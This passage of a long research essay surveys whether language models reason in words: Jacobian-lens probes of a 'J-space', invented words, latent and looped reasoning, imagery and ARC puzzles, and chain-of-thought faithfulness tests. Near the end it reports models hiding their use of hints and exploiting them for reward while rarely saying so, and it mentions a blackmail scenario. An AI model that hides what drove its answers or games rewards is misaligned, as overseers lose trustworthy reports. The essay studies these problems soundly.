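This small part has a large effect on reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the unspoken steps in 90 two-step questions, then split each probe's direction into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the part outside. The 28% fell to 6% when they also blocked the larger part from affecting the J-space in later layers. This is the best evidence that what the lens shows as words is part of the computation and not just a label for it.

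They also suppressed the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active word directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for tokens the model was about to write, so that it could still answer. Even the strongest version hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text is positive or negative, or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Summaries, analogies, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly.

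Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict whether a given task will depend on the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve it. But in the tests, the model's performance on trivia questions without a choice of answers fell below Haiku's. Perhaps recognising a fact needs less of the J-space than producing it.

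### The same information with and without a word

The line-break problem shows how information can exist in both forms. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no number words appeared in the lens. Swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not change the line breaks.

When the researchers asked how long the line was, number words appeared inside the model and it answered "46". The same swap changed its answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the model answered "F", and the swap changed this to "S", although the model never wrote a number. It apparently kept the count in a wordless form for routine use and converted it into words when it had to use it in a new way.

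The two forms can also disagree. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the reading of a probe outside the J-space, which responds to real Python code, hardly changed. So the model can activate a property's name without representing the property as present. It can also represent a property without naming it, as when a sentence in the past tense strongly affected a probe for tense while the word "past" remained far down the lens's list.

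Swapping number words never worked at the ordinary strength, although swapping one country for another changed the model's answers about capitals, languages and the like in 42 of 48 trials. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its representation of a number may not line up with the direction for its word. The second explanation would make sense if Claude represents numbers on something like a helix.

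### What the lens cannot name

The basic lens has one direction per token, so it can only show concepts that are single tokens. It showed "black" as Claude read emails that it could use to blackmail an executive, and "phot" for photosynthesis. Some of what lies outside the J-space may therefore be possible to put into words, but only with a longer word or a phrase.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with an extended lens for about 12,700 common words. To find each word's direction, they averaged the model's activations at points where that word would naturally come next. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis", and it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. Another version uses a second model trained to propose whole phrases. When Haiku 4.5 read a message from someone who had taken a dangerous dose of medicine, the phrases included "this dosage be toxic" and "that's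 dangerous!"

The extended lenses also have problems. The lens for longer words sometimes finds the final answer instead of the steps that lead to it. The phrase version requires training two extra models and still accounts for only about 31% of the variation, on an adjusted measure. No one knows how much of the rest could be put into words with a better lens.

None of the lenses reveals much in roughly the first third of the layers. Those layers may contain nothing that can be put into words, or the average may translate them poorly because they are so far from the output. The lens also lists words without showing how they fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a statement, a question or a denial.

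In the main experiments, the researchers chose questions whose intermediate answers were single tokens, so the unspoken steps had names. These experiments show how a model gets from a web to a spider to eight legs, but not how it would handle a step that has no name, such as the exact shape of an object after a rotation.

### Dehaene and Naccache's commentary

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains their responses. In it, Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, also replicates some of the findings on an open-weight model.

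The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the global workspace theory of consciousness, which holds that specialised parts of the brain work mostly unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace many of them can use. Dehaene and Naccache think that the J-space meets their condition of making information globally available, and see early signs that it also monitors the model's own performance. They consider this a landmark in consciousness research. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

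The commentary is relevant to thinking in words because Dehaene and Naccache believe that human conscious thought relies on symbols, similar to Fodor's language of thought. Neural activity varies continuously, but it could imitate symbols by settling into distinct states. The lens's scores are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest, as Dehaene and Naccache would expect of a continuous system that imitates symbols. The spikiness may partly come from the lens, since it can only express an activation as a list of separate tokens.

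A later experiment avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model inputs that were mixtures of two country names. The activations were also mixtures in the early layers, but from about 38% of the way through the layers, they switched sharply to one country or the other. This switch was visible even without the lens. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind because information seems to enter the human workspace in a similar all-or-nothing way.

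They also point out important differences. The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops, while a standard transformer passes it up through the layers once. The model has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. *J-Space* adds that people can hold images, sounds and movements in their workspace without putting them into words, so Claude's workspace may depend more on language than ours does.

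### Concepts without a word

Researchers also look for concepts without starting from a vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. People or other models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15% of features in any layer belong to the J-space, not counting those that simply trigger the next word. One feature outside the J-space is for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, which English has no single word for but can describe in a phrase.

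Other features have no label that fits, and at some positions the researchers can't make sense of the top tokens in the Jacobian lens. They can't tell whether these tokens reflect noise, concepts without a short name or something they have failed to recognise. Nanda's discovery about Othello shows how easily researchers can miss a concept that a model represents.

One solution is to invent words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new tokens to Gemma 3 4B and trained only each new token's input vector. The training examples paired questions that ended with a request for a "[new word] answer" with answers that illustrated the concept the word was meant to name. The vector can take any value, so the new word doesn't have to mean the same as any combination of old ones.

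Researchers taught a model new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and brevity. On average, using the new word in a request closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal answers and the examples used to teach it. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and tested the explanation by putting it into the request in place of the word. The explanations closed 83% of the gap, although nobody had trained the model to define the words.

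For one concept, the model was much better at following the new word than at explaining it. The word stood for answers that use "like" a lot. It closed the whole gap, but the model's explanation of it closed only 32%. This is closer to tacit knowledge than the addition example, because the model was trying to describe a concept it had just learned rather than repeating a familiar method. The limit was in the model, since "use the word 'like' a lot" would have been a good explanation.

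The experiments also found words that mean something to models but not to people, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms. When asked for synonyms of the new word for one-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". When the researchers then asked it for "a lack answer", its average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Someone who saw "lack" in a model's output might not realise that it meant "be brief".

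People already had names for almost all of these concepts, so the results don't yet show that new words can capture a concept that only models have. The closest case was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, a quality with no obvious description. A person would still need examples to learn what a new word meant, as the grandmasters needed them to learn AlphaZero's chess concepts.

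### Thinking in words during a single pass

Within a single pass through its layers, a model cannot think by running through silent sentences. Researchers have not found word order or grammar in the J-space, though the lens might miss them. The J-space's contents also aren't tied to one language. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the lens alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long". The directions seem to represent concepts that the model can express in several languages.

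The phrase could mean that when a model needs an intermediate result for a new purpose, it tends to use a representation that could also lead it to produce the corresponding word. The evidence supports this for results that have names. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model can act only by producing tokens, or because its inputs and outputs are mostly words. If so, a model that also generates images might develop a visual part of its workspace. The link to words would then come from what the model learned to produce, and models could represent things in forms other than language.

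The fourth premise requires that words be the only form in which a model can hold what it infers, and the line counts and number dials are counterexamples. A weaker version may still be true, in which a model has trouble using information for new purposes unless it can connect the information with a word. The line count doesn't settle this, because a number word was available when the model needed one. A better test would use a result that no word or short phrase could capture, and check whether the model could still apply it to an unfamiliar problem.

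## Reasoning without words: vectors and pictures

A model can track the length of a line or add two numbers without words, at least while it works on a single token. For longer problems, most models write out their steps, which usually helps. But putting things into words makes people worse at some tasks, and models also do worse on some of these tasks when they write out their steps. Researchers have also built models that take many steps without writing, either by feeding vectors back in as input or by drawing pictures. These models offer a more direct test of whether a model can reason about something it can't put into words.

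### When a description gets in the way

In 1990, psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some of them then described the robber's face, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

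Describing a face in words makes people worse at identifying it, but the size of the effect depends heavily on timing. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a large replication in which people described a face they had seen in a video. In 31 laboratories, describing the face straight after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 points. In 22 laboratories, people waited 20 minutes before describing it, and the drop was 16 points.

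The effect was larger when people described the face shortly before the line-up, but the timing should not matter if a description overwrites the memory of the face. This suggests that the memory survives, and that describing a face leads people to look for features they can name, such as a beard, when they need to compare whole faces. In 2004, Joseph Clare and Stephan Lewandowsky proposed instead that describing a face simply makes witnesses more reluctant to choose anyone.

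### Tasks on which chain of thought lowers accuracy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people worse and gave them to models with and without a chain of thought. Performance clearly fell on three of them:

| Task | Model | Answering directly | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | GPT-4o | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
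| Artificial grammar | Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% correct | 62.7% correct |
| Matching faces | GPT-4o | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Matching faces | Claude 3 Opus | 44.0% correct | 29.6% correct |
| Labels with exceptions | GPT-4o | 2.9 rounds to learn | 12.5 rounds to learn |
| Labels with exceptions | Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 rounds to learn | 5.5 rounds to learn |

In the grammar task, the model received 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. People can learn to do this without being able to state the rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before it answers, got 57.7% right on a subset of the problems, while GPT-4o got 94.0% without reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well with and without reasoning, so reasoning did not lower every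 model's accuracy.

In the face task, models had to pick which of five pictures showed the same person as another picture. All the people matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so naming these features could not help. Chain of thought lowered the scores of all six models tested, though for one the drop could have been due to chance.

In the third task, the model learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups. Each vehicle had a unique licence plate, and one other feature predicted the right group for eight of the ten. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o kept relying on that feature and continued to get only about eight right. When the researchers firmly told it to match licence plates, the chain of thought no longer put it at a disadvantage.

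Only the face task shows a limit of language itself. The other two tasks use letters and licence plates, which are easy to write down. In those tasks, the written reasoning seems to have led the models to look for simple rules when a different strategy would have worked better, a mistake that a model reasoning in vectors could also make.

On the other three tasks, the parallel with people mostly did not hold. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences. It made no clear difference when models had to choose how much water to add to an empty glass so that it would reach the rim at the same tilt as the water in another glass. It mostly helped them choose between apartments with 80 features each, because they could look back at every feature, whereas people have to remember them.

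These models date from 2024, and later evidence is mixed. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), which also used artificial grammars, found no significant difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a reasoning model. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models with questions about social intentions but hurt them on some questions about everyday physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models make more mistakes about what people believe when they reason at greater length. Hard questions could cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, but limiting the length also reduced the problem, so longer reasoning probably causes some of the mistakes.

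An earlier study more directly tests what words leave out. *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) asked models questions about how letters look and sound, and people found these questions easy. GPT-4 got over 80% right, but did worse when it used a chain of thought. Its reasoning was coherent but relied on abstract ideas about letters instead of their shapes.

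Researchers disagree about why long reasoning can hurt performance. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two explanations: small errors build up from step to step, or attention can track only a limited amount of information. Neither explanation requires the steps to be in words, so reasoning without words might not solve the problem.

### Feeding vectors back into the model

Latent reasoning leaves out the words between the question and the answer. Its supporters expect it to save time as well as information, because, as Yu and colleagues note, many tokens in a written chain only keep the text grammatical and coherent. The best-known method is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024. It works like this:

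1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the latent phase.
2. It computes a top-layer vector at the last position. An ordinary model would turn this vector into scores and pick a token.
3. Coconut instead uses the vector itself as the input at the next position, and the model runs through all its layers again.
4. After a fixed number of these steps, a second marker ends the latent phase and the model writes its answer.

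Each vector that the model feeds back in this way is called a latent thought. If h(t) is the top-layer vector at step t, the next input is

e(t+1) = g( h(t) )

where g leaves the vector as it is or applies a small learned transformation. This provides the route from the top layer back to the bottom that a standard transformer has only through tokens. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, six latent thoughts allow a series of about 84 layers before the model writes its answer. As the theorems on intermediate steps suggest, the extra depth doesn't require words.

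Training is harder because nobody knows what the right vectors would be. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps. Training then replaces the first written step with latent thoughts, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. CODI, a method from 2025, trains one model to solve the same problem both by writing out its steps and by reasoning in vectors. It also pushes the model's activations just before the answer to be similar in both cases.

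Looped models run the vectors through the same layers several times while computing each token. Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained one with 3.5 billion weights in 2025. It has two initial layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two final layers. With 32 repetitions, the vectors pass through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More repetitions improved its results on reasoning problems. Unlike Coconut, it learned to use the loop from ordinary training text, without a training stage that replaced written thoughts with latent ones.

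Some evidence suggests that looping works at a larger scale. Later in 2025, researchers led by ByteDance reported that their Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion on many tests. They attributed the gain to better use of knowledge, since the looped models did not seem to store more of it. But a looped model can still write a chain of thought, so these results don't show that it could do without one.

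### Why capacity is not use

The usual argument for latent reasoning is that a vector can hold far more information than a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits, so one vector of 65,536 bits could hold as much information as about 3,950 tokens.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, state the two limits more generally:

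- written reasoning: at most N × log₂ V bits, for N tokens from a vocabulary of V
- latent reasoning: at most T × g × d × B bits, for T steps of g vectors, each with d numbers that hold B reliable bits

B is probably well below 16, since small differences between activations may have no effect. But even with one reliable bit per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold as much information as 247 tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that latent thoughts could therefore carry richer, non-linguistic information that a written chain of thought would lose.

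These are upper limits and don't show what the vectors contain. A latent thought is the result of a fixed calculation on the question, so it cannot add information that the question and the model's weights lack. It is useful because it saves work, as a floor plan does compared with a list of sentences about the same room. One well-chosen intermediate result may save more work than thousands of bits that no later layer uses.

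The model also has to learn to put useful results there. To test whether it would learn this by itself, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with latent thoughts on school mathematics problems and rewarded only the final answer. It did no better than a model that answered straight away. The training signal mostly reached the first latent thought and hardly changed the later ones. The vectors also drifted away from the region the model used for written steps, without settling into anything useful.

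Training on written steps works much better. Chen and colleagues found that a model was more accurate when a decoder could recover more of the written steps from its latent thoughts. Forcing each vector to lie close to an encoding of its written step tended to lose information. Requiring only that a decoder be able to turn the vector back into the step preserved more.

Other methods take the same approach. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, train a model to reason in vectors and then translate the vectors into written steps without seeing the question again. This makes the vectors easier to read, but it also trains the model to encode what people wrote. These vectors are closer to shorthand for sentences than to thoughts that sentences can't express. So most current work on latent reasoning tests whether a model can reason without writing words, and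 provides little evidence about whether its reasoning can go beyond what words can express.

### Parallel search, with and without the loop

Some results seemed to show that latent thoughts can do something that is hard to do in sentences. Suppose every wug is both a dax and a fep, each of these belongs to further categories, and the question is whether Sam, who is a wug, is a blick or a zorp. A written chain of reasoning follows one path at a time and backtracks if that path leads nowhere. It would often be quicker to follow every path at once, one level at a time, which computer scientists call breadth-first search.

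Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on problems like this. After the first latent thoughts, the model gave several categories substantial probability, and with more thoughts it concentrated on those that led to the answer. The researchers interpreted this as a parallel search in which one vector held several possible paths.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested whether the pattern depends on feeding vectors back. They trained a model through the same sequence of stages as Coconut but replaced its latent thoughts with filler tokens, which do not carry results from one step to the next. This model showed the same pattern. In another model, they kept the feedback but mixed up the order of the training stages, and the pattern reversed. The apparent search therefore seems to come from the order of training rather than the feedback.

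They then removed the latent thoughts from the trained models and had them answer directly. These are the percentages of correct answers for GPT-2:

| Model | Categories | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
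| Coconut, mixed training order | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On the category problems, Coconut beat written reasoning by 19 points but did almost as well without its latent thoughts. Gradually removing the written steps apparently taught the model to find the answer in a single pass. Coconut's best-known advantage over written reasoning therefore doesn't come from thinking in vectors.

On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% without its latent thoughts, so it was relying on them. Even with them, it did worse than the model that wrote out its steps. The version with the mixed training order improved without latent thoughts, from 30.8% to 39.1%, perhaps because it had often been trained without a full set of them.

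Removing the thoughts can't show everything they do, because another part of the network might compensate for their absence. Aswal and colleagues therefore also kept the thoughts and looked for the directions in them that most affected the answer. Strongly amplifying these directions changed some answers even on the category problems, where removing the thoughts had made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that a model's use of latent thoughts is a matter of degree. But amplification can produce vectors the model would never compute by itself, so this is weaker evidence than the arithmetic result.

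### Larger models

GPT-2 small has only about 124 million weights. When Aswal and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, which is about ten times larger, Coconut got 99.6% of the category problems right with or without its latent thoughts. On arithmetic, removing the latent thoughts lowered its accuracy from 33.2% to 12.1%.

The comparison with written reasoning changed more. The larger model got 96.8% of the category problems right with written steps, so Coconut's lead shrank from 19 points to about 3. On arithmetic, written steps reached 53.3%, and their lead over Coconut grew from about 6 points to 20. One likely reason is that a larger model has learned more about language before latent training begins, so it makes better use of writing. CODI, which trains the vectors differently, scored 44.6% on arithmetic, closing part of the gap.

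Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, which covers models with up to 8 billion weights. They found that a linear map could turn latent thoughts into good approximations of the activations at the end of each written step. When they edited the early latent thoughts to favour a chosen answer, the most effective kind of edit changed 24.1% of answers. They conclude that latent thoughts are compressed but faithful versions of reasoning steps.

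Some of Chang and colleagues' own results suggest otherwise. Removing every latent thought changed only 10.7% of answers. When they gave the model the latent thoughts from a different problem, 2.5% of its answers changed, compared with 95% when they swapped written chains. They emphasise that the swapped vectors more often shifted the model towards the other problem's answer. But with so few answers changing, the model can't be relying very much on its latent thoughts.

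### Are mental images pictures?

People seem to have a form of thought, mental imagery, that is neither a sentence nor a vector. Someone who wants to know whether a sofa will fit through a door may picture turning it. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such images resemble pictures, and the debate applies to models too.

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of block figures and asked whether they were the same figure seen from different angles. The time people took to answer grew steadily with the difference in angle, as if they were turning one figure in their minds at about 60 degrees a second. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues later had people memorise a map of an island and imagine moving from one landmark to another, which took longer when the landmarks were further apart. Kosslyn argued that people scan an inner representation laid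 out in space, where distances correspond to distances in the scene.

Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the underlying representation was more like a description. He pointed out that people know, often tacitly, that looking across a greater distance takes longer. When asked to imagine moving across the island, they may reproduce that timing without scanning anything. When people had to give the compass direction from one landmark to another without imagining the journey, distance no longer affected how long they took.

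John Anderson argued in 1978 that response times alone could not show whether people reason with mental pictures or descriptions. A theory that uses pictures can predict the same times as one that uses descriptions, if the two theories assume different mental operations. Researchers face the same problem when they try to infer the format of a model's reasoning from its answers.

Brain research has supported Kosslyn's side, though not decisively. In 1999, he and his colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the primary visual cortex, which is organised like a map of what the eye sees, slowed people's comparisons of striped patterns from memory. But people blind from birth also take longer to compare shapes by touch when the angle between them is larger, so the timing doesn't require visual images. About 2% of people report no visual imagery at all, according to Xie and Alanwar. In 2010,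 Adam Zeman and colleagues described a man who had lost his imagery but still answered accurately in a mental rotation task.

If Pylyshyn was right, a system that has only descriptions could do everything people do with imagery. On Kosslyn's view, it would need another method, which might be slower or less reliable.

### An umbrella from two letters

In 1989, Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah ran a classic experiment that seemed to require mental pictures. They asked people to close their eyes and combine simple shapes. For example, people who imagine a capital D, turn it a quarter turn to the left and put a capital J underneath often see an umbrella.

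Morgan McCarty and Jorge Morales gave language models tasks of this kind in *Artificial Phantasia* (2025). They wrote dozens of new items so that the models could not have seen the answers, and presented the items only as text. They tested 100 people on the same items. The best models did better than the average person, and reasoning models did best when they used more reasoning tokens.

The umbrella problem can be solved in words. A D has a straight line on its left and a curve on its right. A quarter turn to the left moves the line to the bottom and the curve to the top, which makes a dome. A J is a vertical line with a hook at the lower end. Placing the dome on top of the J makes an umbrella. A model could take each step without seeing anything, using facts about letters and rotation that it could have learned from text.

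McCarty and Morales conclude that reasoning of this kind may be enough for tasks that psychologists thought required imagery, which supports Pylyshyn's view of what is possible. Their result doesn't show that people or the models solve the tasks this way. A model could build something like a picture in its activations while it writes, much as Othello-GPT learned to represent a board from lists of moves. Most leading models of 2025 had also trained on images, so the result can't show how much a model could learn from text alone.

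The items are also easy to describe in words, because they use letters and simple shapes and the answers are common objects with names. Someone picturing a friend's face from the side has no such list of parts to work with.

### Models that draw

Several systems now make pictures as part of their reasoning. In *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024), Sachit Menon, Richard Zemel and Carl Vondrick had GPT-4o write a short program to draw a picture, then gave it the resulting image. On some tasks, such as recognising pictures made of typed characters, the model got nothing right with an ordinary chain of thought but up to 92% right with drawing. The program is text, so the model could already specify where everything went, but the picture showed spatial relations that it would otherwise have had to work out.

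*Visual Sketchpad* (2024), by Yushi Hu, Weijia Shi and colleagues, also tested the same models with and without the ability to draw, for instance to add a line to a geometry diagram. Drawing raised scores by an average of 12.7% on mathematics and 8.6% on questions about images. On the image questions, the models could also use specialised vision programs, so the gain there doesn't come only from having a picture to look at.

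In both cases, the model also reasoned in words. Yi Xu and colleagues removed the words in *Visual Planning* (2025). They trained a model only on images and video frames, then taught it to solve mazes and similar puzzles by generating a picture of the scene after each move. With reinforcement learning, it solved about 81% of the puzzles, compared with about 54% for a model of similar size trained to write its moves. Before reinforcement learning, the two scored about the same, so drawing alone does not explain the lead. Still, the model planned several moves ahead without language, which shows that a sequence of pictures can serve as a chain of thought.

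Written explanations can be better than extra pictures for teaching a model to answer questions about images. In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) used written explanations to train an image-reading model to reason in as few as three latent steps. They report that it did better on eight benchmarks than methods that learn latent thoughts from additional images, and that it ran about ten times faster than a model that wrote out its reasoning. For many questions about an image, the useful intermediate results may be ones that people can put into words, such as the number of chairs in a room.

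A model may also ignore the picture it has. When Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models text and images that disagreed, many of the answers repeated the text. They also tested a robot-control program, which carried out the written instruction in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task, but in none when the arrangement of objects had always been enough to identify the task in training. Models seem to rely on either words or pictures, depending on which training made easier to use.

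### Grids as digits

The best-known test of reasoning on unfamiliar visual puzzles is ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill in every closed shape or to let coloured squares fall to the bottom.

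People see these grids as pictures, but language models usually receive them as digits, with one digit for each colour. A short diagonal line of 3s would look like this:

```
0 0 3
0 3 0
3 0 0
```

The model reads the rows one after another. If each cell and each line break takes one token, a cell in a grid 30 cells wide is 31 tokens before the cell directly below it. Attention can connect the two, as it does in the grid for edit distance, but the model has to learn which cells are neighbours, while a person can see it by looking.

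How the puzzles were encoded made a large difference to how well early models solved them. In 2023, Yudong Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 simple ARC puzzles when the grids were written as digits. It did better on one-dimensional versions, where the parts of an object stay next to each other in the text. GPT-4 solved nearly twice as many puzzles when a separate program listed the objects in each grid.

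In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues compared digits and images directly, using simpler puzzles and newer models. The models produced far fewer correct grids with images, but many of the rules they described were still right, so part of the problem was applying a rule accurately to a picture. With digits, the best models were often correct, but they relied on superficial patterns in the grids more often than people did. A correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has understood the puzzle as a person would.

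ARC-AGI's abstract visual puzzles don't require language. In 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described a looped network with only 7 million weights, trained on puzzles of this kind and no text. The network repeatedly revises a vector representation and its proposed answer. It solved 45% of the puzzles in a test set of the original ARC-AGI, more than several large language models at the time, but only 8% in the harder second version. Its training included the example pairs from the test puzzles, so the puzzles weren't entirely new to it. Still, the result shows that a loop over vectors can solve many such puzzles without using words.

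ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the single grids with small games that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning by trying moves and keeping track of their effects. Each frame is a 64 by 64 grid with 16 possible colours, which the game's interface supplies as an array of numbers. At 4 bits per cell, a frame takes up 16,384 bits, so a vector of 65,536 bits could in principle hold four frames.

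### What a solved grid can show

A system can solve some problems that people solve by looking, even when it receives digits instead of a picture. This counts against the idea that spatial reasoning is beyond any system that takes in symbols one after another. It also supports the reply to Susanne Langer that a line of symbols can describe an arrangement with no linear order.

A language model that solves a grid puzzle written in digits may not have solved it in words. Digits are text but not sentences, and between tokens the model might represent the grid as something like a map. It might also write a program to do the spatial work. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network cannot have used words, but for a large language model that writes thousands of tokens before each answer, researchers would have to find out which written steps and which activations the answer depended on.

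ARC puzzles are also unusually easy to write down. A grid of ten colours can be written as digits without losing any information, and most of the rules can be stated in a sentence or two. The face task is closer to what people mean by something outside language, because all five candidates fit the same verbal description. A stronger test of non-verbal reasoning would use problems like the face task. The same model could solve them using written steps, latent thoughts or drawings, with the same amount of computation for each. Researchers could then remove or swap the intermediate steps, as Aswal and colleagues did, to check that the model had used them.

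## What a model's words reveal about its reasoning

Most of what people can observe of a model's reasoning is the steps it writes before its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates, from a sample of 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, that almost a quarter also treat it as a way of interpreting the model. A model's account of its reasoning can be clear but wrong. When Claude described carrying the one, it had actually used a different method, though it wrote that description after answering. Steps written before an answer may be more closely connected to it, and researchers have found ways to check whether they are.

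### Computation, report or accompaniment

A chain of thought may be part of the computation, as the digits on the page are in long division. It may report what led to the answer. Or it may only accompany an answer that the model would have given anyway. One passage can be both computation and report, because an intermediate result that the model needs may also show a reader how it got there. Each possibility has its own test:

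| The written steps are | Test | Result that supports this |
|---|---|---|
| part of the computation | edit a step and let the model continue | the answer changes to fit the edit |
| a report | plant a hint that changes the answer | the steps mention the hint |
| an accompaniment | cut the steps short and ask for the answer | the answer stays the same |

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited and truncated the reasoning of a model with 175 billion weights. In one question, 30% of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who own at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2% from five options.

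The model continued from an edited version of its steps in which 24% had been changed to 20%. It calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although its original answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%. The edit changed the answer, so the model was using the written steps.

To test whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer, one could stop the text before the multiplication and ask for the answer. If the model still chose 7.2%, it didn't need the remaining steps. For the hint test, one could add that a professor favours 24%. If the model then chose 24% and defended it without mentioning the professor, the steps would be a poor account of why it chose that answer.

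Lanham and colleagues used eight sets of multiple-choice questions, four of which appear below. The last two columns show roughly how often cutting the text or inserting a mistake changed the answer, averaged over the possible positions in the text.

| Questions | Correct without steps | Correct with steps | Changed by a cut | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
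| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied on its reasoning steps most for algebra, where they also helped most. On the logic questions, the steps often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so text can be part of a computation without improving the result. On easy science questions, the model nearly always gave the same answer no matter how little of its reasoning it could use.

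The steps a model writes on easy questions can still be correct, just as someone who knows 7 × 8 by heart can write out a correct derivation. An inserted mistake may also leave the answer unchanged because the model processed every word and corrected the mistake.

Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion weights depended on its reasoning steps more than smaller or larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* checks whether this holds for other families of models. Its title suggests a problem with the test. A model that can already answer correctly without its steps depends on them less, so the score may partly reflect how good the model is.

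### Hints that models use without mentioning

The hint test goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts. In some prompts, someone suggested a wrong answer, and in others, the right answer to every sample question was option A. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the models' written reasoning never mentioned these features.

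Those models wrote out their steps only because they were prompted to. Korbak and colleagues point out that training pushes such steps, like any other output, to look helpful and harmless. Training for reasoning models mostly rewards the final answer, so one might expect their written steps to reflect their reasoning more accurately.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often to earn rewards, but they acknowledged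 doing so less than 2% of the time.

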